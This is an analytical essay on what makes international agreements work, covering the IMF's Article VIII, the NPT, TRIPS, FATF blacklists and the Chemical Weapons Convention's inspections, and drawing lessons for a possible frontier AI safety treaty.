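Hoffman and colleagues looked for design choices that improved the results of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms showed any promise, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement mechanisms provide for a specific sanction or consequence, which a body such as a court or committee can impose. This might be a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body.

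This favours Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who thought deep agreements need penalties, over the Chayeses, who doubted that sanctions were worth the effort. But states that expect to comply have little to fear from a penalty clause, so treaties with penalties may attract members that would have complied anyway. The sample also contains only treaties that states agreed to, so it leaves out any negotiation that collapsed because one side demanded penalties.

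The result on transparency does not contradict Coe and Vaynman, who argue that monitoring makes an arms deal possible because the other side can respond to cheating it sees. Monitoring that leads to no response would probably achieve little. The result is also an average over five fields, so it cannot show the effect of transparency specifically in weapons treaties where a rival is ready to rearm.

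Treaties negotiated through economic organisations, such as the WTO, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Economic organisations mostly produce economic treaties, so this result may reflect the difference between fields. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to work better, especially in forums with fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Poirier also mentioned that the countries in a small group may already be like-minded, in which case the size of the forum would not be the cause.

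Researchers found larger effects when they measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that treaties work less through legal duty than through socialization, in which governments absorb expectations from one another while they negotiate. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms would predict this. But governments may also sign when their policy is already changing for other reasons.

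### A dispute over an IMF rule

Political scientists have debated this problem most closely over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s founding treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as imports. This promise can become inconvenient when a government runs short of foreign currency. The IMF neither rewards states for accepting the article nor punishes those that don't, so any effect of accepting it would have to come from something else, such as a government's reputation with investors.

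In 2000 Simmons found that states that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than other states in similar economic conditions. She concluded that the commitment had given states more to lose by going back on the policy.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) uses Simmons's data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997 and argues that most of this difference existed before the commitment. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent in the few years before signing. The IMF usually urged members to sign only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The two groups would differ in health from the start, so a later difference would be weak evidence of the drug's effect.

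Researchers can correct for differences they can measure, such as economic growth or currency reserves. A government's determination to open its economy is harder to measure, and it could lead a state both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Von Stein therefore estimated two things together:

propensity to sign = measured conditions + μ

propensity to restrict = measured conditions + ε

Here μ and ε stand for everything the data leave out. If they are unrelated, the usual comparison gives the treaty's true effect. If they are negatively correlated, the states most inclined to sign would have restricted less even without signing, and the usual comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second figure could be due to chance. After correcting for these correlations, signing made restrictions 13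 percentage points less likely for a state in its first year without them, and had almost no effect after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to break the rule in a later crisis, and its public promise may deter it. They also argued that reforms before signing may be an effect of the treaty, if a government makes them to ensure it can keep its promise.

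Simmons and Hopkins objected on statistical grounds that von Stein had changed several parts of the analysis but attributed the whole difference to selection. To test this, they reran her model with both correlations set to zero, which assumes that no hidden motive affects both decisions. If hidden motives explained the gap, the estimate should have returned to around 27 points, but for states in the first year since their last restriction, it rose only from 9.8 to 13.7. Most of the gap came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a state's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins also found a flaw that they said made von Stein's estimates unreliable even with unlimited data.

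They then used matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that was similar beforehand. They compared each of 66 signatories, over the six years from four years before signing to one year after, with similar periods in which a state did not sign. They matched on past restrictions and on the estimated probability of signing, which took account of signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

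| Estimate | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Raw difference in the data | 50 points (26 percent against 76 percent) |
| Simmons, correcting for measured conditions | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, correcting for hidden motives too | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching similar states | 24 points in the year after signing |

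The last estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the data fit both a slight effect and a very large one. Matching also assumes that the paired states have no hidden differences, which von Stein disputed. Simmons and Hopkins could find a close match for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. The others had no good counterpart among the states that did not sign, which is a sign of how strongly states select themselves into a treaty. There is still a good case that Article VIII had some effect, but no reliable estimate of its size.

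### Nuclear weapons

The selection problem is more severe for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A state with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by joining, and a state that wants them has good reason to stay out. The treaty's strong record may therefore partly reflect which states joined. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, the inspections that check on nuclear material. Only North Korea has withdrawn.

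In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the preferences that lead states to join the NPT. They concluded that states that had ratified it were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their two main explanations were that the treaty gives states information about each other's capabilities and intentions, so states have more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics helps keep governments to their commitments.

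Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 earlier quantitative studies of the treaty, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their results as varied. Its subtitle raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", which means that no method, however sophisticated, can separate the treaty's effect from other causes using the available data. Those causes include military rivalries, which increase demand for weapons, and transfers of sensitive technology, which increase supply.

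Suppose that 100 states join a treaty and 3 of them later try to build a bomb, while 3 of the 5 states outside it also try. The rates are 3 percent for members and 60 percent for outsiders. The treaty might have restrained dozens of members, or it might have restrained nobody, and the outsiders stayed out because they already wanted the bomb. The rates would be the same in both cases. They also depend heavily on the decisions of a few states, since the outsiders' rate would have been 40 percent if only two of them had tried.

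Comparing members with non-members can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If a state outside the treaty gives up its weapons programme because its rival has joined, the treaty has worked, but this restraint shrinks the measured difference between members and non-members. This error is especially likely with arms control and environmental treaties, because their benefits often reach non-members.

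### Voluntary standards that became law

*A "Conveyor Belt" From International Standards to Domestic Regulation?* (Hale, Lecavalier and colleagues, 2026) examines whether governments later turn voluntary standards into law. It focuses on net-zero policy, which aims to cut greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance what remains. The paper compares how much the rules demand and how firmly governments enforce them in Brazil, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

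One set of rules requires companies to disclose their emissions and climate risks. Voluntary disclosure grew after a small non-governmental organisation began asking companies for it in 2000. Financial regulators later set up a group to write common guidelines, which an international standards board then took over. By 2025, 36 jurisdictions that together produce more than 60 percent of the world's economic output were using the board's standards or moving towards them.

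Brazil, China, the EU and the UK now require companies to make demanding climate disclosures, including emissions in their supply chains, although their climate policies otherwise differ greatly. The United States is the exception, as its securities regulator adopted a disclosure rule in 2024 but declined to defend it in 2025. In a shorter account under the same title, Hale, Lecavalier and Gupta add that when the EU and Canada were pressed to relax their rules, they delayed them and covered fewer firms but kept the content close to the international standard.

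The other set of rules covers carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions. Each credit certifies that someone has avoided or removed emissions elsewhere. More than a dozen certification schemes compete for buyers, each with its own criteria. The rules are weak in all five jurisdictions, and they differ roughly as one would expect from each jurisdiction's domestic politics.

Hale and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the standards agree. When they do, regulators can copy a ready-made text and reformers can unite behind it. Multinational firms, which prefer one rulebook to several, may ask their own governments to adopt it. When standards conflict, governments can accept all of them, including the weakest, to keep the market large. Hale and colleagues expect the same mechanisms in AI governance.

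The study does not claim to have proved the cause, and it could not have done so with only two kinds of rule in five jurisdictions. The economics of the two also differ, since disclosure rules require firms to provide information, while sellers of carbon credits earn money from lax criteria. Drezner's theory suggests another possibility, that standards converge when the powerful economies already want similar rules. The study measures what the law requires, so it meets the test of legal duty but does not show whether companies emit less. Its one exception is the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, so the finding is harder to apply to AI.

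### Averages and a treaty without precedent

No state has yet joined a binding treaty on frontier AI safety, so nobody can estimate the effect of one. Past treaties supply a base rate, the frequency of success among similar cases, but that rate depends on which treaties count as similar. Security treaties, which a frontier AI treaty may resemble, have had no measurable effect on average. But if the treaty gave members access to advanced chips or to each other's markets, they could withhold those benefits from a violator, as members of trade treaties can, and this ability probably helps trade treaties work.

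Individual treaties can also do much better than the average for their type. Environmental treaties showed no measurable effect as a group, but members of one of them, the Montreal Protocol, phased out CFCs. The protocol had trade measures, a fund for poorer countries, and leading states that wanted to act. Drafters of an AI treaty can copy the trade measures and the fund, but not the leading states' willingness to act. The safest inference from the pooled evidence is that states would need some other strong reason to comply with an AI treaty that had no penalties.

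Even a treaty that mostly screens could be useful if its terms, such as admitting inspectors, discourage governments that intend to cheat from joining. Other states would then see from ratification who is likely to comply, which could give them the assurance that Barrett says some governments need before they act.

The success of a frontier AI treaty would be hard to measure because it aims to prevent rare disasters. If it halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 82 to 90 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be likely with or without the treaty, so they would be very weak evidence that it worked. Researchers would have to study conduct instead, such as which safety tests developers run and whether they delay a model that fails. They would also need records from several years before the treaty opened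 for signature, since countries may change their policies before they sign, as many IMF members did.

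## Intellectual property standards enforced through trade

Trade treaties had the best record in Hoffman and colleagues' review, and governments have tried to use them to set rules on other subjects. The most ambitious attempt is the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which sets minimum standards for patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets for every WTO member. More than a hundred ministers signed it in Marrakesh. The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* asks why they gave up control over something as fundamental as property law.

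Most of their countries stood to lose money. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention for a limited time, which rewards research but raises prices. A country whose companies own few patents pays those prices mostly to foreigners. In 1995 American companies and individuals received more than half of the world's royalties and licence fees, according to Cheng's *Power, Norms, and International Intellectual Property Law* (2006). India therefore granted patents on the process for making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so an Indian company could sell the same drug if it found another way to make it.

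### Deadlock at the UN

The main patent treaty before TRIPS was the Paris Convention of 1883, which is administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. It obliges members to treat foreign inventors like their own citizens, but lets them decide what to patent and for how long. In the 1970s developing countries asked to revise the convention so that they could restrict patents and issue compulsory licences for drugs. A compulsory licence lets a company make a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for a payment. Industrialised countries entered the talks to prevent any weakening of patents and later demanded stronger ones. The talks had failed by 1985 (Sell, 2010, *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*).

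Countries could not resolve the deadlock at WIPO. Developing countries had the votes there, but the countries that owned the technology would not accept weaker rules. The technology owners also had little to offer in exchange for stronger ones, because WIPO dealt only with intellectual property. In trade talks, they could offer access to their markets or threaten to withdraw it.

### The companies' draft

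American law already linked intellectual property to trade. Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act allows the US government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices, and companies can petition it to do so. In 1984 Congress made poor protection of intellectual property an explicit ground for retaliation, even if the other country had broken no international rule. It also made good protection a condition for the lower tariffs the United States granted to poorer countries.

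Edmund Pratt, the head of Pfizer, chaired a committee of executives that advised the US president on trade. In early 1986 he and John Opel of IBM met the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, who wanted intellectual property on the agenda of the next trade round. Yeutter warned them that Europe and Japan would not support this unless their own industries pressed them to. Pratt and Opel contacted other chief executives and formed the Intellectual Property Committee, with about a dozen member companies, including Merck, Monsanto, General Motors and DuPont.

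The committee won over its European and Japanese counterparts, and in 1988 the three groups published a draft agreement based on the industrialised countries' own laws. American film, music and book companies had been harder to persuade, because they thought threats against one country at a time worked better than a treaty. They supported the plan only if the government kept Section 301.

According to Sell's *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the companies got most of what they wanted. Money and access do not fully explain their success, because Pfizer also helped lead a campaign for rules on foreign investment in the same trade round, and the resulting agreement disappointed the campaign's backers.

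### Changing the alternative

The Uruguay Round opened in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Ten developing countries, including Brazil and India, opposed putting intellectual property on its agenda. They assumed that if they blocked an agreement, the subject would stay with WIPO and nothing would change for them.

The United States used trade penalties to press other countries to strengthen their intellectual property protection. In October 1988 it put 100 percent tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. The same year Congress created a procedure called Special 301, under which the Trade Representative must name the countries with the worst protection each year and open an investigation within 30 days. Under the original rules, the Trade Representative then had six months to decide whether to act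 and another 30 days to carry out any action. India, Brazil and Thailand became targets during the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations.

Sell describes this as a change in the reversion point, the outcome a country can expect if negotiations fail. Suppose a country would lose 3 units from stronger patent rules. It would refuse them if refusing had no penalty, but accept them if refusing brought tariffs that would lose it 5. A country's signature is therefore not evidence that it expected to gain from the treaty, because it may have signed to avoid a larger loss.

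Brazil and India held out until 1989. They and other developing countries eventually accepted a multilateral deal, hoping that common rules would end the American threats. Shadlen (2004), in *Patents and pills, power and procedure*, explains that this hope was reasonable because international rules can also bind stronger states, even though developing countries have limited control over the rules' content.

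### One package

In the previous trade round, a country could accept some agreements and decline others. The Uruguay Round produced a single package, so any country that wanted to join the WTO had to accept TRIPS. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their tariff commitments to any country that stayed outside the new organisation. This was a large non-party measure, since a holdout would have lost guaranteed access to the world's two biggest markets.

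In return, industrialised countries promised to phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing by 2005 and to cut farm subsidies. Cheng argues that developing countries used their one real source of power, withholding consent, to obtain economic concessions. They also kept the right to refuse patents on medical treatments and on plants and animals.

TRIPS obliges members to grant patents for 20 years from the date of application in almost every field of technology, including medicines. They must also protect computer programs by copyright and give owners a way to enforce their rights in court. Rich countries had one year to comply. Developing countries had five, plus another five for fields their patent laws had not covered, which is why India began to grant patents on medicines themselves only in 2005. The least developed countries originally had until 2006, but WTO members have extended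 that deadline three times, most recently to 2034.

### What happens to a state that loses a case

A WTO member that accuses another of breaking TRIPS must first try to settle the matter. If that fails, a panel of experts rules on the complaint. The system provided for appeals to a standing Appellate Body. The losing state can no longer veto a ruling, as it could under the old GATT, but it gets a reasonable period to change its law. If it does not, the winner can ask to suspend trade concessions worth as much as the harm it has suffered, so a country that breaks a patent rule may lose exports of clothing or fruit.

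One of the first cases against the United States shows that winning a ruling may not change the losing country's law. In 1999 the European Community challenged an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying the copyright owners. The panel ruled in 2000 that the exemption was too broad. The United States accepted the ruling and agreed to change the law, but Congress did not act. Arbitrators then put the European loss at about €1.2 million a year, and in 2003 the United States agreed to pay $3.3 million to cover three years. The arrangement expired at the end of 2004, with the law still unchanged.

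The United States complained in 1996 that India had no proper system for receiving drug patent applications during the transition period. India lost its appeal in 1997 and amended its patent law in 1999, shortly before its deadline.

Retaliation is not an effective way for a small country to put pressure on a large one. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to withhold intellectual property protection worth $21 million a year from Americans. Antigua never did so, and the United States kept its restrictions.

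### "Piracy" and the price of medicines

Supporters of stronger protection called unlicensed copying "piracy", which implied that it was theft even in countries where it was legal. Jack Valenti, head of the American film industry's association, used the term to press for trade action against countries that copied films. In 1984 he helped found an alliance that represented more than 1,500 companies and gave the U.S. government estimates of their losses from piracy.

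The legal vocabulary had also shifted. Sell points out that people once regarded patents as privileges, which a government may grant or refuse, and that American courts often called them monopolies. Calling them rights implies that governments have a duty to protect them.

These arguments had most of their effect in Washington, where officials worried about the trade deficit and wanted to make American industry more competitive. There is little sign that they persuaded India or Brazil, which gave in under the threat of sanctions. Sell (2008) describes how, in later campaigns, the industry also claimed that counterfeiting threatens security, which gained it the support of police and customs agencies.

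The AIDS epidemic gave opponents a stronger moral argument. In 2000 the drugs that kept HIV patients alive cost more than $10,000 per person a year in rich countries. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. About forty drug companies were then suing South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, but they dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world. *"Rights" and wrongs* (Forman, 2008) argues that the lawsuit and the public anger it provoked transformed the global approach to AIDS treatment in Africa.

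Sell and Prakash (2004), in *Using Ideas Strategically*, treat the dispute as a contest between a business network and a network of non-governmental organisations. The campaigners could oppose the WTO's rules without rejecting patents altogether. Oxfam's *Cut the Cost* accepts that patents encourage investment and innovation, but argues that the rules sacrificed the public interest to corporate lobbying.

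Brazil became the test case. Its law required patent owners to manufacture their products in Brazil, and if they did not, the government could license a local producer or import generic versions. Brazil used the law to supply cheap HIV drugs, and in early 2001 the United States asked for a WTO panel to rule on it. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières and other groups said the complaint endangered a successful AIDS programme. Brazil also filed its own complaint about a similar provision in American patent law. The United States withdrew its case within months, in return for Brazil's promise to consult it before applying the law to American patents, so the panel never ruled on whether the Brazilian law was legal.

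In November 2001, WTO ministers in Doha adopted a declaration on TRIPS and public health. It states that members "can and should" interpret the agreement to support their right to protect public health, and confirms that each country may decide when to issue compulsory licences. *Reframing the issue* (Odell and Sell, 2006) attributes the result to a coalition "lacking obvious power" that faced careful opposition from drug companies and their governments. A paper summarised by The Communication Initiative stresses that campaigners drew mass media attention in rich countries by presenting patents as a matter of saving lives, and that the developing countries stayed united. It also helped that US officials had threatened to override the German company Bayer's patent on an antibiotic weeks earlier, after someone sent anthrax through the American mail.

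The declaration still left countries without drug factories unable to import what they needed, because TRIPS required a company with a compulsory licence to produce mainly for its home market. A WTO decision in 2003 created an exception, but using it required a lot of paperwork. Countries used it once in the next six years, when a Canadian company sent 260,000 packs of HIV drugs to Rwanda.

In *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment*, Morin and Gold (2010) investigated why governments had adopted a mechanism that hardly anyone could use. They interviewed 54 people involved and analysed more than a hundred press releases and open letters. Participants admitted in private that the mechanism was unworkable. But all sides had publicly committed to finding a consensus, and none wanted to be blamed for ending the talks without one. The low use is somewhat weaker evidence of the mechanism's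 failure than it appears, because India could still supply many drugs that had never been patented there.

The wider declaration was more useful in practice than the 2003 mechanism. Thailand issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug efavirenz in 2006, and Brazil did the same in 2007. Even so, the United States moved Thailand to a more serious Special 301 list in 2007 and cited its compulsory licences among the reasons.

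### Power and norms

The adoption of TRIPS fits Drezner's theory that standards spread when the largest markets agree. The United States, Europe and Japan wanted the agreement, and the rest of the world accepted it. Sell objects that market size cannot explain the timing, since the United States had the same large market when its proposals failed in the 1979 trade round and at WIPO. It succeeded after Congress had created a procedure that let it credibly threaten to restrict access to that market. This objection amends Drezner's account more than it refutes it, because the same procedure would have given a small country no leverage.

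Cheng accepts that power decided the negotiations, but argues that norms can influence or even settle a dispute. He defines a strong norm as one that people feel they ought to follow, or that benefits those who follow it even if nobody enforces it. In his account, the negotiations lacked such a norm because countries did not share an expectation about how far to protect inventions, and most developing countries saw no benefit in strong protection. The side with more economic power therefore prevailed.

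His main evidence that norms can overrule power is that the United States agreed to change its law after losing two TRIPS cases. Later events weaken this argument. In the broadcast music case, the United States paid compensation for a time but never complied. In the case about trademarks that Cuba had confiscated, Congress did not amend the law until 2024, 22 years after the ruling. India, which had more to fear from retaliation, complied with a TRIPS ruling within two years.

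The Brazilian dispute is better evidence for Cheng, who attributes the American withdrawal to the power of campaigners and treats them as participants with their own resources. But their main resource was an argument that voters in rich countries found convincing, so in this case their power came from a norm. Morin and Gold note that Drezner himself calls access to medicines a deviant case. They also quote Odell and Sell's conclusion that if the dominant powers' preferences had been enough, there would have been no declaration, or only an expression of sympathy.

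Moral pressure therefore changed the regime, but only after trade pressure had established it, and the change was limited. The 20-year patent on medicines survived. Campaigners also had unusually favourable conditions. The victims were identifiable, a cheap alternative was already on sale, and the campaigners' opponents were suing the South African government that Nelson Mandela had led.

### Compliance and resentment

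Few treaties have changed national law as much as TRIPS. Countries that had never had a patent office set one up, and countries that had excluded medicines from patents began to cover them. Enforcement has been weaker. *TRIPS and Its Contents* (Yu, 2020) reports that industrialised countries began to complain about poor protection in developing countries soon after the 2000 deadline. A government can pass a copyright law to satisfy its trading partners and still give its police little reason to enforce it.

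Some countries adopted stricter rules than TRIPS required. Sell cites research on French-speaking Africa, where some of the world's poorest countries adopted some of the world's strictest rules through a regional patent organisation. TRIPS requires rich countries to give technical help on request, but their patent offices had little incentive to explain the exceptions poor countries could use. This kind of compliance results more from dependence on foreign expertise than from threats.

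Estimates of the cost to developing countries vary widely. Yu cites a World Bank estimate that more than $20 billion would flow to the main technology-producing countries and a paper by the economist Michael Finger that put the cost to developing countries at $60 billion a year. Critics in the first decade called the agreement coercive and imperialistic.

By the treaty's 25th anniversary in 2019, most of this criticism had faded. Yu offers five explanations and leaves readers to choose among them. They include the treaty's flexibility, the economic progress of many developing countries, and the stricter terms of later American trade deals. For example, TRIPS sets no minimum period for protecting the test data that drug companies submit to regulators, whereas American trade agreements of the 2000s required at least five years. If the stricter deals explain the change, developing countries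 may prefer TRIPS because the alternative has again become worse, without necessarily having come to believe in its rules.

### Enforcement without an appeals court

The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments to it. A government that loses before a panel can now leave the ruling without legal force by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Saudi Arabia did this in 2020, after a panel found that it had failed to prosecute a pirate broadcaster of Qatari sports channels. The United States did the same that year, after a panel ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods, which it had imposed in a dispute over technology and intellectual property.

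The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals between them. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a TRIPS case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. But the United States did not join the agreement, so a country that wins a case against it has no sure way to make the ruling final.

The United States can still use Section 301. In July 2025 it opened an investigation of Brazil that covered intellectual property among other complaints. Developing countries accepted TRIPS partly to escape this kind of pressure, but they are only partly protected from it while still bound by the agreement's obligations.

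### Money-laundering rules without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has a similar reach without creating any legal duty. The G7, a group of large industrialised democracies, founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the FATF began to combat terrorist financing as well after the September 2001 attacks. It has about forty members and issues forty recommendations. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies that work with the FATF.

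Experts from other governments evaluate each country's laws and practice. Countries on the FATF's gray list get a plan with deadlines. The FATF puts the worst cases on a separate black list and asks all countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. It cannot fine anyone, and most of the pressure comes from banks, which treat a listing as a sign of risk and may ask for more documents, delay payments or close the accounts of banks in the listed country. They are cautious partly because they fear their own regulators. In 2012, for example, the British bank HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion, largely over weak controls on money laundering.

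Blacklisting can work quickly. The FATF named 23 countries and territories on an earlier version of its blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and had removed them all by October 2006. Russia, which was on the first list, passed a law against money laundering in 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Julia Morse, 2019) tested whether listing a country changes its policy. From 2010, a country became a candidate for the FATF's list if it failed at least 10 of the 16 most important recommendations. Morse compared when listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard, and found that listed countries did so sooner. Her evidence also suggested that listing works through market pressure, since it matters most to governments that compete for international capital.

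The FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have the most room to improve, so a simple comparison could exaggerate the effect of listing. Morse corrected for measured differences, but unmeasured ones may remain, as in the studies of the IMF's Article VIII. Separate evidence on capital flows makes her explanation more credible. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's economic output.

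Reputation may add to the financial pressure. The political scientist J. C. Sharman found that states copy foreign rules after being blacklisted because they fear losing social acceptance. Sell applies his argument to the American lists of countries with weak patent protection, where she sees the same sequence. Officials in a specialised field want their foreign colleagues to think well of them, even if the rules do little for their own country.

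As with TRIPS, countries have changed their laws faster than their practices. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. Market pressure also fails against countries that were already largely cut off from international banking, such as North Korea and Iran, which have spent many years on the black list.

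### Conditions that the two cases support

In both cases the states with the largest markets wanted the standard, and a country that refused it stood to lose something it could not easily replace. Both conditions were needed. American companies could draft a patent treaty, but India and Brazil would not have joined without the threat of losing exports. The FATF's published list was effective only because banks in New York and London acted on it.

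Legal form mattered less. The FATF's recommendations changed laws in countries that had no duty to follow them, while a binding ruling failed to change American copyright law. A treaty did give weaker states a place to bring complaints against stronger ones, which a list does not, though its value depended on the stronger state's willingness to comply.

Outsiders could also define and check their demands, which helped. Anyone can read a statute and see whether a patent lasts 20 years or whether financing terrorism is a crime. It is much harder to see whether the police enforce the statute, and compliance in both regimes is weakest on enforcement.

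The role of moral framing is less clear. Talk of piracy and organised crime helped supporters recruit allies at home, but there is little evidence that it persuaded reluctant governments without economic pressure. The medicines campaign did persuade powerful states, but it asked them to relax a rule, which is easier than getting them to accept a costly new one.

Neither case shows that market pressure can bind the country that applies it. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying the true owners of companies, but the FATF did not put the country on its gray list. Congress passed a law to close the gap. The law took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it. Plans to enforce AI rules through market access would face the same problem, because the states with the most valuable markets also host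 the leading developers.

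## The chemical weapons ban and its inspections

States that lead in a technology sometimes accept binding limits on it. The United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the poison gas that governments declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both destroyed everything they had declared while foreign inspectors watched. The convention forbids its members to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. It was the first treaty to both outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction and provide inspectors to check that states had given them up.

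### From Geneva to Paris

Germany, France and other states promised at The Hague in 1899 not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. No modern army had yet fought with gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium. Cylinders are not projectiles, so Germany could claim it had kept its promise. Other armies soon used gas too, and by 1918 it had killed about 90,000 people and injured more than a million.

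The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war. It let states make and store both and provided no inspectors. Many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, so the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed it, but the army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and chemical companies campaigned against it in 1926, and the Senate did not consent to ratification until 1974.

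Italy was a party to the protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Iraq was a party when it gassed Iranian soldiers in the 1980s and, in March 1988, killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas had injured Iranian soldiers, but the Security Council never penalized Iraq, and several powerful governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one.

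Negotiators in Geneva worked on a complete ban through the 1980s and disagreed mainly about inspections. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987 under Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials then began to worry about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, as they did with the missile treaty of the same year. The final text protects an inspected state better than the 1984 draft did. In 1990 the two powers agreed to destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

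### Defining a chemical weapon

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Waterworks purify water with chlorine, and factories make plastics from phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. The convention therefore defines a weapon by its purpose. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against gas, and police work. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

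The rule covers poisons that governments had not thought of when they wrote it. In February 2026 five European governments announced that samples from the body of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any of the convention's lists. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, who then led the organisation, replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

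However, inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so they also need a list of chemicals to look for. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use. The last column of the table gives the number of industrial inspections in 2025, when inspectors made 200 visits in 39 countries.

| Group | What belongs in it | Examples | Inspections in 2025 |
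|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and their closest ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry does not make in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 10 |
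| Other plants | Factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | Plants that could switch to making weapons | 130 |

Members can change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. If the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the annual conference of all members decides. Members added the Novichok family of nerve agents this way. The addition took effect in June 2020, two years after one of them was used in an attack in England.

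### Declarations and inspections

A state that joins has 30 days to declare its weapons, its weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle relevant chemicals. It updates the civilian part every year. Thresholds keep small users out of the system, so a plant has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. A state may keep at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, mainly for medicine and testing gas masks.

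Routine inspections compare these declarations with what is on the site. They can reveal that a declared factory is making something else, but they do not search for undeclared factories. The convention has a separate procedure for that, the challenge inspection, which any member may demand at any place in another member's territory. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

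The accused state can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, remove papers from desks or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. It can also keep them off the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, while they watch the exits. This compromise addresses the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which an inspection that proves compliance also exposes a state to its rivals.

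Nobody knows how well the compromise would work, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. Governments have preferred to raise suspicions in private or to use investigations the accused state has agreed to.

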